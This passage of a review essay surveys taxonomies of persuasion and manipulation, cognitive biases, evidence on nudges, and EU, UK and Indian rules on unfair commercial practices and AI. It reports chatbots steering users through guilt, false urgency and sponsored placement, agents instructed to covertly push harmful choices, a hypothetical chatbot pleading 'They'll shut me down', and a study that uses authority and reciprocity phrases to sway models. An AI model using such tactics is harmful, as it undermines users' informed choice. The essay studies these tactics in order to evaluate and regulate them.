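The definitions also differ in what they specify. Promise is defined by its form ("if you comply, I will reward you"), debt by its content (a past favour), and liking by its purpose (putting someone in the right mood). An annotator can therefore correctly assign one sentence to several entries. For example, "After all I've done for you, only a selfish brother would refuse" is both debt and negative altercasting.

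One proposed remedy was to record a message's features separately instead of sorting whole messages. Eight of Marwell and Schmitt's techniques combine two features: whether a consequence is good or bad, and whether it comes from the speaker, the nature of things, the listener's feelings or the opinion of others. An annotator could record the father's remark as a good consequence that comes from other people's opinion, without having to choose between esteem and expertise. The same record could include whether the listener had already refused, which none of the 16 names conveys. Someone would still have to decide which features matter, and a list of features is harder to remember than a name like "guilt trip".

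Some researchers moved away from lists and studied persuaders' goals. In *Coordinating compliance and face goals within persuasive messages*, Wilson examined how people seek compliance while also trying to make a good impression and to protect, or sometimes damage, the other person's identity and independence. His results were mixed. Researchers have still continued to publish new lists of named strategies.

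### A taxonomy for conversation

Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025) present one of the most recent typologies in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, grouping 42 techniques under seven strategies. Their search of three databases returned 2,129 records, and they drew on 34 articles. They excluded mass persuasion and kept techniques that appeared in several kinds of one-to-one conversation, such as negotiations, family discussions and online grooming. They credit Marwell and Schmitt as a source for five of the seven strategies. Their list includes persistence and reminding someone of a commitment. It also includes making a request, which Marwell and Schmitt's 1967 list lacked.

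Two members of the team that made the list applied the seven strategies to 495 utterances from 12 transcripts and agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.97. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that people outside the team could apply the full list, because the conversations were already divided into utterances and the raters didn't have to choose among all 42 techniques.

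Muir and colleagues then asked 164 people in the UK to imagine that someone was using each technique to get them to do something they might not want to do, such as hand over money or steal from an employer. Participants placed 40 of the techniques on a scale where 1 meant persuasion, 4 manipulation and 7 coercion. They also rated each technique from 1 to 7 for how harmful it would be, how hidden the speaker's intentions would be, and how well it would work on them. The table gives some of the average ratings.

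| Technique | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Harm | Hidden intentions | Would work on me |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present logical reasons | 1.92 | 2.27 | 3.54 | 4.17 |
| Be friendly and helpful | 2.96 | 2.11 | 5.06 | 4.23 |
| Remind of scarcity | 3.29 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 2.92 |
| Give compliments or flattery | 3.64 | 2.39 | 4.13 | 3.08 |
| Persistence | 4.17 | 4.02 | 2.34 | 2.89 |
| Elicit feelings of guilt | 4.49 | 4.56 | 3.13 | 3.16 |
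| Make receiver feel indebted | 4.86 | 4.42 | 2.98 | 3.17 |
| Apply peer pressure | 4.87 | 4.60 | 2.66 | 2.71 |
| Threats | 6.60 | 6.17 | 1.71 | 2.70 |

Participants thought that friendliness, humour and personal disclosure hid the speaker's intentions best, but rated all three as fairly harmless. They thought guilt and peer pressure were more harmful but easier to see through. The researchers had expected the opposite pattern, with people seeing the more hidden techniques as manipulative or coercive. The results fit poorly with Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation as hidden influence, but they don't refute it, because someone can know what a speaker wants without noticing how he is getting it. For example, a user may know that a chatbot is designed to get her to subscribe and still not notice that its friendliness is making it harder to refuse.

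Muir and colleagues warn that harmless-looking techniques can set up harmful ones, as when a romance scammer spends weeks being charming before asking for money. In the researchers' trial transcripts, building rapport was especially common in the online grooming conversation. A judge that checks only for threats and guilt appeals would miss this rapport-building.

Averages are hard to interpret on a single scale from persuasion to coercion. An average near 4 could mean that most people consider a technique manipulative, or that some call it persuasion and others coercion. "Make a request" averaged 3.52, but its ratings varied more than those of any other technique, with a standard deviation of 2.23, so the average probably doesn't mean that people consider asking for something nearly manipulative.

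A statistical grouping of the ratings produced only two clusters, persuasion and "manipulative-coercion". Eighteen techniques belonged mainly to the first and 12 to the second, while ten, including emotional pleas and promises of reward, did not clearly belong to either. People who strongly dislike being influenced rated the techniques in general as more harmful, more effective and more hidden than people who mind it least. Evaluators who ask laypeople to label a chatbot's replies could therefore get different results by recruiting different people.

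The ratings also don't show which techniques work. Participants thought threats would have little effect on them, but people do give in to threats. Muir and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.42 between how effective people expect a message to be and how effective it is. They plan experiments that measure what people do.

### What AI researchers have borrowed

Suppose a fitness chatbot suggests a paid plan and the user declines. It replies, "You told me on Monday that you were serious this time." She declines again, and it says, "I've planned every one of your runs since June." The taxonomy of Muir and colleagues covers the reminder of a commitment, the attempt to make her feel indebted and the persistence. Miller's seven devices, which he wrote with speakers addressing a crowd in mind, don't clearly cover any of them. In *The Influence Codebook*, Kazemitabar,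 Bayat and colleagues (2025) watched people try to convince each other during a simulated corporate crisis, and also studied the order in which they used such techniques.

AI researchers have made some use of this work. *Unraveling SITT* (2025), which proposes a taxonomy of social influence techniques for analysing text, notes that computer scientists' own lists of persuasion techniques typically have no more than ten entries. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) draws on Muir and colleagues' taxonomy, Cialdini's principles and a list of ways to talk models into breaking their rules. It does not cite Marwell and Schmitt, whose categories it uses only through Muir and colleagues' taxonomy.

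They were also studying how people influence machines. They gave five language models two contradictory instructions at once, such as to argue that remote work improves productivity and to argue that it reduces it. Given only these instructions, the models usually tried to follow both. The researchers then added a short phrase before the second instruction and counted how often the models followed only the second. They left out threats and intimidation because they wanted harmless requests.

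Appeals to reciprocity, direct commands and claims to be in charge were among the most effective strategies, and the strategies ranked similarly across the models. One of the reciprocity phrases was "I've been patient and understanding with you." Marwell and Schmitt would probably have called this debt, but there was no past patience to repay, because each test was a single message with no earlier conversation.

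## Lists of cognitive biases

A catalog of cognitive biases lists errors that people predictably make, often because they rely on mental shortcuts, whereas Marwell and Schmitt listed things a persuader does. The catalog doesn't cover how a persuader would use these errors. For example, a car dealer can use anchoring by naming a high price, a charity by printing £100 as the first box on its form, and a chatbot by asking whether a customer would pay more than £900. An annotator therefore still has to decide whether a figure in a chatbot's reply is there to pull the customer's estimate upwards or just answers her question.

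### From three heuristics to over a hundred biases

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, grouped 13 biases under three heuristics. With representativeness, people judge how likely a man is to be a librarian by how much he resembles one. With availability, they judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. With anchoring, they start from a number and adjust it too little.

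Popular catalogs, such as Wikipedia's list of cognitive biases, now have well over a hundred entries. Most entries come from separate lines of research, so no small set of principles like the three heuristics explains why the errors occur or when to expect them.

Some cognitive biases lead to opposite errors. "Judgment under Uncertainty: Heuristics and Biases" (1974) describes an experiment in which participants read about Dick, a capable and well-liked man of 30. The description gave no clue to whether he was an engineer or a lawyer, yet it led participants to ignore how common engineers were in the group. They put the probability that he was an engineer at 0.5, whether the researchers had said that engineers made up 70% or 30% of the group. The article also reports that people who see balls drawn from an urn usually give good evidence too little weight. Someone with a list that includes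 both errors can explain almost any mistake afterwards, but a persuader needs to know beforehand which error to expect.

### Anchors, defaults, decoys and frames

In the best-known anchoring experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel showed. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

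Jacowitz and Kahneman later measured anchoring with an index, which divides the gap between the two median estimates by the gap between the two anchors:

(45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect, and 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchors did. In their own 1995 study, described in *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 students first estimated 15 quantities without an anchor. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as low and high anchors for another 103 students, whose estimates shifted towards the anchors on every question.

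A default is the option people get if they do nothing. Research on defaults grew out of experiments that William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser published in 1988, in which people choosing among investments or budgets were more likely to pick an option when the researchers described it as the existing arrangement. The most famous example is organ donation. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) reports that Johnson and Goldstein compared European countries and found registration nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumes consent. Those countries count everyone who does nothing as a donor, so the gap partly reflects how few people fill in forms. In Johnson and Goldstein's online experiment, which required less effort, 82% agreed to be donors when they had to opt out, compared with 42% when they had to opt in.

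The decoy effect occurs when adding a third option makes one of the original two more appealing. Suppose one phone plan offers 10 GB for £10 and another offers 30 GB for £20. The seller adds a third with 25 GB for £22. Nobody should want it, since the £20 plan is cheaper and has more data, but it makes the £20 plan look better without doing the same for the £10 one. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed the effect in 1982 by giving people choices like this with and without the decoy. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites shifts of 20–30% in human choices.

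Gain-loss framing means describing the same outcomes as either gains or losses. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 problem, a disease threatens 600 people. One group of participants chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, with a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. The other group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die, with a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Both groups had the same options, and the gamble saves 200 people on average (600 × 1/3). Yet 72% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and only 22% when it was described as 400 people dying.

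Researchers sometimes use "framing" more loosely. In one problem in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), people choose between public transport and a car, with or without information about sustainability. The information changes what they know as well as how the choice is worded, so a shift towards public transport need not be a bias.

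### Which effects replicate

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) calls anchoring one of the most robust and widely replicated findings in research on human decisions, and *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have replicated the framing effect many times. In 2014 the Many Labs project tested both effects on more than 6,000 people. Its anchoring questions included the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, according to *Privacy-preserving Meta-analysis through Low-Rank Basis Hunting* (2026). The anchoring effect was stronger than in the original study, while the framing effect was about half its original size.

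The decoy effect is less dependable. In 2014 Shane Frederick and his colleagues reported that the effect largely depends on describing every feature with a number. It vanished when people tasted a drink or saw a photograph of a hotel room. A chatbot that compares phone plans in a table may therefore be better able to use a decoy than a shop with the goods on display.

A bias that appears reliably in the laboratory may not give anyone much power over decisions that people care about. The largest body of evidence on how much power it gives comes from nudges, which change how options are presented without removing any or changing financial incentives. Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's d of 0.43, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, this means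 that about 67% of people who received a nudge scored above the average of those who did not, compared with 50% if nudges had no effect.

Mertens and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which arises when researchers publish successful experiments but not unsuccessful ones. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022), using a method that averages over several ways of correcting for this bias. The table gives their estimates of d.

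| Type of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise results only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as reframing or social norms | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults or the range of options | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The title of their paper is easy to misread, because the data for all nudges together were about equally likely with or without an average effect. The analysis of the most precise results found weak evidence for a small effect. There was clear evidence against an average effect only for information and assistance nudges. The evidence was inconclusive for structure nudges, which include defaults. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, got averages between −0.01 and 0.08 using three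 other corrections, but named defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

The average may also be the wrong measure. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised averaging such different effects. One study in the collection, for instance, found that cafeteria customers ate more when they received larger portions. Maier and colleagues' reply, Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, accepted that the variation is an important issue. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that a corrected average near zero depends on assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically around it, which would mean that many nudges were harmful and went unpublished. Most nudges might instead do very little while a few do a lot.

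Replication Index also calculates that the positive effects in the critics' models average between 0.26 and 0.44. This is weaker support for nudging than it sounds, because the positive effects would average about 0.24 even if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. A designer choosing a nudge doesn't know beforehand whether it will have a positive effect, though this matters less for a chatbot that can try several approaches and keep the one that works.

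### Gigerenzer's objection

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks that many supposed biases are sensible ways of coping with uncertainty. El-Sayed and colleagues cite his argument that intuition and simple rules can lead to better decisions than complex analysis when a situation is uncertain. In one study, he and Daniel Goldstein asked American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people. About 62% of the Americans and all of the Germans answered correctly. Many of the Germans had heard only of San Diego and guessed that it was larger.

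Similar arguments apply to defaults and frames. An employee who keeps her company's default pension may reasonably assume that someone competent picked it. A patient who hears that 90% of people survive an operation may take the surgeon's choice of words as a recommendation. Even the disease problem is open to dispute. Some participants may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400, which would make the two certain options different.

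Gigerenzer also argued that some biases shrink or disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of the probability of a single event. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that biases occur in judgements of frequency too. Their 1974 article already had an example, in which most people wrongly think that more English words begin with *r* than have *r* as their third letter. They had also never claimed that heuristics are generally bad. They called heuristics "quite useful" in 1974 and "highly economical and usually effective" in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983).

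Gigerenzer's view is hardest to defend for the wheel of fortune, since nobody could sensibly treat a random number as advice about the United Nations. His case is stronger on defaults, but persuaders can exploit sensible rules too, as Cialdini pointed out. Trusting a default is reasonable when a careful employer chose it, but it costs the customer money when a seller has made the most expensive plan the default.

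### When every presentation favours something

El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation partly as exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics, and their 2024 map has a group of entries for altering the choice environment. But any answer that presents options has to arrange them somehow. A chatbot that compares three pension funds has to mention one of them first, and it has to say that a fund made money in nine years out of ten, that it lost money in one, or both. If a presentation counts as manipulative whenever it happens to trigger a bias, almost any effective answer is manipulative.

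The definition leaves out intention, so it can't limit exploiting a bias to cases where the persuader chose a presentation because it would sway the person. It has to rely on its third condition, that the output is likely to make the person's decision-making worse. That condition needs a baseline, but there is no neutral answer to use as one, because every version of the pension answer has some order and wording.

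Evaluators could partly avoid this problem by changing only which fund pays the chatbot's owner a commission. If the order of the funds, the suggested default and the framing in terms of gains or losses all change to favour that fund, the commission is affecting the presentation. The test doesn't require a theory of what the model intends. However, it would not show that the customer decided badly, and it would miss a model that favours the same fund regardless of which one pays the commission.

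Secrecy doesn't distinguish the acceptable cases from the others either. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, telling people about a nudge doesn't change how susceptible they are to it, but their susceptibility does depend on whether they already wanted the option it favours. This is mildly reassuring about defaults, but less so about a chatbot that can ask what the user wants and then describe the option it is promoting in those terms.

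### Experiments with AI-written text and chatbots

*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested framing in AI-written text. A recommender system showed 529 people hotels or instant coffees that matched their stated preferences, with explanations written by a language model. Some explanations left out sustainability, some stated the sustainability facts plainly, and the rest presented those facts through framing or through a social norm, which tells people what others choose.

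Plain facts left choices essentially unchanged, although people rated those explanations more highly. Framing raised the share of sustainable choices to 69%, and the social norm raised it to 67%, both significantly above the group whose explanations left out sustainability. Since plain facts had so little effect, the extra effect of framing must come largely from presentation. The researchers say their method preserves autonomy because it doesn't change the options. They acknowledge that others might call their nudge a persuasive cue.

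The result looks surprising given *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), which reached the conclusion in its title after adjusting for publication bias. But choosing a greener coffee from a short list of products one already likes is a much smaller step than changing how one heats a house. The participants read explanations and couldn't reply, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in a conversation.

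In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) used a chatbot to give 756 people either a simple or a complex task, followed by one of three decisions adapted from Samuelson's experiments on status quo bias. After the simple task, the results agreed with earlier studies in two of the three decisions. The complex task shifted the effects in the direction the researchers expected, which would be consistent with tired people leaving things as they are, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case.

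Other experiments let the chatbot choose its own methods, which makes them more realistic but less informative about any one bias. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI agent. Agents instructed to covertly influence them moved their preferences towards harmful options significantly more than a neutral agent did. Such an agent may use anchoring in one reply and flattery in the next, so the result cannot be attributed to either.

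The bookselling experiment by Salvi and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the effect of the order of options and that of everything else a chatbot can do. A fifth of the books were sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked one 20% of the time. When the chatbot placed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of participants chose one, compared with 61.2% when chatbots were instructed to persuade. Placing the books first therefore added about 7 percentage points over chance, and persuasion added another 34. Warning participants that some books were promoted, and labelling each of those books, reduced the 61.2% only to 55.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

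## Legal blacklists of unfair commercial practices

Lawmakers, like AI evaluators, have to decide which attempts to influence people go too far. The EU's main rules on this are in the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005), which covers how businesses treat consumers before, during and after a sale. The directive allows ordinary marketing that influences people, such as brand building and incentives, as long as customers can still make an informed decision.

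The directive includes a blacklist of practices that are illegal in all circumstances. An authority doesn't have to prove that a blacklisted practice affected anyone's decision. Some entries cover things that AI evaluators also look for, such as false deadlines and emotional pressure, but specify more exactly what the seller must have done.

### A general clause, two tests and a list

Under the directive's general clause, a practice is unfair if it both falls below the standard of care that people can reasonably expect from an honest trader and is likely to "materially distort" the average consumer's economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision, and so causing them to make a decision about a product, such as buying it, that they would not have made otherwise. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition of manipulation similarly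 requires that the output be likely to make someone's decision-making worse, but it doesn't require a different decision.

The directive has more specific tests for misleading and aggressive practices, which its preamble calls by far the most common kinds. A trader can mislead customers by making a false statement, presenting true information deceptively, or leaving out something the average consumer needs to know. The last of these covers much of what Miller called card stacking. Courts and authorities, unlike an LLM judge reading a transcript, can require a trader to produce evidence for a factual claim, and can treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak.

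A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair the average consumer's freedom of choice in a way likely to change their decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure someone. A court has to consider the timing and persistence of the practice, any threatening or abusive language, any unreasonable obstacles to cancelling a contract, and whether the trader knowingly exploited a serious misfortune.

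Suppose a widow tells an insurer's chatbot that her husband died last week, and it replies that he would have wanted her to take the more expensive policy. A court could take her bereavement into account only if the insurer was aware of it. Lawmakers in 2005 had little reason to consider whether a company is aware of something that a customer has told only its software.

Both tests refer to the average consumer, who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. An experiment in which most people fell for a sales technique would not decide a case by itself, because the standard is not statistical. If a trader aims a practice at a particular group, such as children, the court considers the average member of that group. The standard suits a television advertisement better than a chatbot that adapts to one person, whose weaknesses may not be typical of any group.

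The European Parliament and Council's blacklist is Annex I. Its first entries ban false claims to have signed a code of conduct and the display of quality marks without authorisation. Amendments from 2019 covered online selling, including bans on fake reviews and undisclosed payments for higher search rankings. EU Monitor counts 35 entries, but that total predates further additions in 2024. Several of the newer entries concern environmental claims. One, listed by EU Monitor, bans calling a product carbon-neutral because the company has offset its emissions.

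### How an entry separates pressure from persuasion

Annex I doesn't ban most appeals to authority, only specific false ones, such as displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Three other entries, on pressuring customers, show that a practice doesn't always have to involve a falsehood to be banned.

| What the seller does | Condition in the entry | Would the truth be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
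| Says that a product, or an offer on it, will be available only for a very limited time | The statement is false, and its purpose is to get an immediate decision and deprive customers of time to make an informed choice | Yes |
| Gives customers the impression that they cannot leave the premises until they have agreed to a contract | The impression is enough, even if the door is unlocked | No |
| Tells a customer that the seller's job or livelihood is at risk without the sale | The seller says so explicitly | No |

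The entry on limited time allows a seller to use scarcity, one of Cialdini's principles, if the scarcity is real. A shop may announce that its sale ends on Sunday if it does end then. If the same price is still offered on Monday, the main evidence is in the shop's own records, and the authority does not have to find out what customers were thinking. It does have to establish the purpose of the statement, but a countdown clock beside a "buy now" button has few uses other than to hurry the buyer.

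The entry on leaving the premises applies whether or not the trader says anything false, because no version of the practice is acceptable. A salesman at a holiday-club presentation could break the rule by standing in front of the door and saying that they just need to finish the paperwork. But if a chatbot tells a user that she can't close the chat until she has chosen a plan, an authority would probably have to use the general test for aggressive practices, because she is not on anyone's premises.

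The livelihood entry is the most interesting of the three because it bans a statement even when it is true. A door-to-door salesman who will lose his job unless he makes one more sale may not tell the customer so. Cialdini's ethical test would apparently allow him to, since he isn't faking anything. The drafters presumably thought that someone deciding whether to buy a vacuum cleaner should not have to take responsibility for the salesman's livelihood. But the entry bans only explicit statements, so he might still be allowed to hint at his situation by saying that it has been a difficult month.

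A chatbot that says, "They'll shut me down if you don't subscribe," appeals to the customer's sympathy much as the salesman does. But the directive defines a trader as a natural or legal person, or someone acting on that person's behalf, and a chatbot is not a person in law and has no livelihood to lose. A court might still find the message misleading or aggressive, but the authority would have to show that it was likely to affect the average consumer's decision, which a blacklist is supposed to make unnecessary.

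### Dark patterns and the British and Indian lists

The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* defines dark patterns as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. A familiar example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to a flight. Dark patterns include layout and defaults as well as wording. Researchers have borrowed the idea for DarkBench, a test of chatbots. TechCentral.ie's *EU unveils Digital Fairness Act to curb manipulative online sales tactics* reports that the European Commission found manipulative marketing tactics on more than 80% of popular shopping sites and apps, and estimated that such practices cost EU consumers €10.3 billion a year.

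The UK kept the European approach after Brexit. Its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has a general prohibition and a schedule of 32 practices that are always unfair, most of which come from the EU list. The schedule includes false deadlines and telling consumers that the seller's livelihood is at risk if they don't buy, and Parliament added fake reviews. The larger change was to enforcement. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a trader broke these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, without going to court as it previously had to. Ministers can also add practices to the schedule by regulation, without a new Act.

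India's Central Consumer Protection Authority issued guidelines in 2023 that deal only with dark patterns. They name 13, using terms from web design, whereas the EU list mostly uses terms from shops and doorstep selling. "Basket sneaking" means adding items to a customer's basket without consent, and "confirm shaming" means using fear, shame, ridicule or guilt to get someone to buy a product or keep a subscription. One example in the guidelines is a travel site that makes customers choose the words "I will stay unsecured" to decline insurance.

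Two of the Indian names are especially relevant to AI evaluation. "False urgency" is also one of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted, but the Indian definition requires a false statement or implication that is likely to mislead someone into acting immediately. "Nagging" covers repeated and persistent requests. The Indian list can be this broad partly because it is less certain. The authority describes its examples as guidance and allows that different facts could lead to different interpretations, so a company can't treat them as a complete set of rules the way it can with Annex I.

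### Article 5 of the AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, has no list of specific techniques. It refers to subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques, and separately to exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Its description of distorted behaviour closely follows the 2005 directive, except that the decision no longer has to be about a product. Article 5 could therefore apply to a chatbot that manipulated someone into refusing medical treatment, even if nobody was trying to sell them anything.

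In exchange, the authority has to show actual or likely significant harm, a requirement that Akbulut and colleagues did not adopt for their experiments. The table compares what the authority would have to show if a chatbot selling a £40 course falsely told EU customers that a discount ended that night.

| Rule | What the authority has to show |
|---|---|
| Annex I of the directive | The deadline was false, and its purpose was to get an immediate decision without time for an informed choice |
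| The directive's test for misleading practices | The deadline was false or deceptive and likely to change the average consumer's decision |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | The technique was manipulative or deceptive, it had the aim or effect of distorting behaviour, and it caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm |

Losing £40 would hardly count as significant harm for most people, so the blacklist is a much better tool here. The law firm Goodwin describes the AI Act's obligations for chatbots as minimal unless the chatbots engage in explicitly manipulative practices.

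Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices, whether manipulation is prohibited depends largely on the harm it can be expected to cause. One example is a well-being chatbot that exploits users' vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive exercise without rest or water. Article 5 would apply if some users could be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, even if the provider did not intend it. Another example is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. The guidelines do not consider this prohibited, because the discomfort of quitting is not significant harm. Susser and colleagues would presumably still call it manipulation, since the influence is hidden.

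Authorities can act against a chatbot under consumer law without proving manipulation. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into the Chinese company DeepSeek for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. The authority closed the case after DeepSeek committed to improving its warnings. The case shows that existing consumer law can apply to chatbots without being changed, but because it concerned missing information, we can infer little from it about how a court would treat a guilt appeal.

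### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. It would keep the general clause, the tests for misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist. As of December 2026 it is not law. Kennedy van der Laan's *European Commission Publishes Proposal For The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted on 4 December that it still had to go through the EU's legislative procedure. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the rules would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover in major cross-border cases.

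The proposed blacklist has 62 entries, ten of them dark patterns, according to CIOtrends' *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech report. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026) gives examples, including false claims that there is "Only 1 left", default options such as pre-ticked boxes, and buttons that make customers say "I don't like good deals" to leave a mailing list.

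Only the first of these examples depends on a false statement. A pre-ticked box may describe the insurance and its price accurately. Lawmakers can still object that a customer who overlooks the box has not really agreed to pay, without settling the argument among researchers about how strongly defaults affect people on average. The shaming button is closer to the appeals to guilt that an LLM judge looks for, and it raises the same problem of deciding what counts. Lewis Silkin includes "We're sad to see you go" among its examples of shaming. If the final rule bans a sentence that mild in all circumstances, it will also ban many ordinary polite messages.

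The proposal also includes a general ban on traders designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that an interface can be auditory as well as visual, so the ban would probably extend to voice assistants. A chatbot's replies are arguably part of an interface that the trader operates, even though no designer wrote them. The examples of blacklisted dark patterns mostly concern buttons, boxes and notices, so the general ban may matter more than the list for long conversations.

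In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome two changes to the definitions that could matter just as much. The first clarifies that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. A chatbot that makes someone feel guilty about ending a free conversation sells her nothing, but it could still distort a decision that the law covers. The second recognizes that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, and not only because they belong to a category such as children, which would help the widow in the insurance example. A separate provision would let adults switch off features that simulate relationships to encourage compulsive use.

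The proposal is more cautious about personalised persuasion. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities was the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. The draft restricts advertising based on profiling only when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor or when the advertising uses sensitive data, such as health information. A chatbot that infers from a conversation that an adult is lonely or short of money might avoid this restriction, although the general rules on unfair practices would still apply.

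Other rules cover AI agents that can make contracts for a consumer. William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that if an agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, the agent must disclose this and ask the customer to confirm, even if she has allowed it to buy things without asking. The warning and labels in Salvi and colleagues' bookselling experiment had a weak effect, so disclosure may not help much. Confirmation, unlike a label, gives the customer another chance to refuse, but the agent may already have persuaded her by then. CIOtrends reports that the law firm Bristows has asked whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as payment for proposing the contract. If it doesn't, many shopping agents could avoid the rule.

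### What a closed list leaves out

The main advantage of a blacklist is that everyone can know in advance what is illegal. A trader can check its website against the entries, and an authority can build a case from what the trader did without running an experiment on customers. Two officials looking at the same price records should usually agree on whether a deadline was false, unlike the experts and laypeople who judged Akbulut and colleagues' hard examples. This is partly because the entries include more conditions than a name like "appeal to guilt", and partly because officials can demand the records.

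These advantages require a trader and a product. When Gemini argued for one side of a public policy, it wasn't promoting anything for sale, so its guilt appeals would not have been commercial practices even if a company had deployed it to the public. In a May policy brief, DSA Observatory (2026) recommended extending the law to "digital commercial practices", which would include all the influences, designs and interactions that people encounter online. This would close many gaps, but it would also cover nearly everything a chatbot says, so the authority would have to distinguish good influences from bad with little help from the definition.

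Closed lists also become outdated. The directive dates from 2005, and its first amendments did not apply until 28 May 2022, according to the European Commission. The Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission itself add dark patterns to the blacklist. Sibony and colleagues want this power to cover the whole blacklist, since traders invent unfair practices offline too. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether such bans are an essential part of the legislation, because only Parliament and the Council may change essential parts.

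Even with faster updates, someone has to notice a practice and describe it precisely enough to ban it. This is easier when a website shows every visitor the same countdown clock than when a chatbot words its pressure differently for each customer. The chatbot might tell one customer that only two places are left. It might tell another, who has mentioned that she always puts things off, that this is the kind of decision she regrets postponing. An authority can easily check the first claim against the number of places, but the second may be true, and to stop it the authority would have to go back to the general tests and argue about what the average consumer would have done.

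## How AI manipulation lists combine these sources

Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation use lists that combine entries from several of these older inventories with newer work on chatbots and robots. The 2024 map by El-Sayed and colleagues shows this best, because an appendix gives the research behind its entries. They thought a complete list was infeasible, so they call the map only a starting point.

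### Six mechanisms and 37 features

El-Sayed and colleagues list 37 features that can make an AI system more persuasive. They group these under six mechanisms, or psychological routes to persuasion. Five of the features, including gaze and gesture, matter only if the system has a body or an avatar.

| Mechanism | Features | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and rapport | Politeness, shared interests, mirroring, flattery, sycophancy (agreeing with the user whatever the truth), claims to a relationship with the user | Cialdini, and experiments with computers and virtual characters |
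| Anthropomorphism | Saying "I", human names or roles, simulated emotion, tone of voice, and the five features that need a body or avatar | Research on robots and chatbots |
| Personalisation | Remembering the user, using data that identify her, adapting to her preferences, views, personality and mood | Studies of tailored nutrition advice, and AI research |
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable replies whatever the context, unlabelled synthetic content, false identity, false authority | Research on deception by AI systems |
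| Manipulative strategies | Social conformity pressure, negative emotions such as guilt and fear, gaslighting, othering, scapegoating, threats, empty promises | Psychology, rhetoric, philosophy and studies of discourse |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Anchoring, defaults, decoys, gain-loss framing, cherry-picking | Behavioural economics and psychology |

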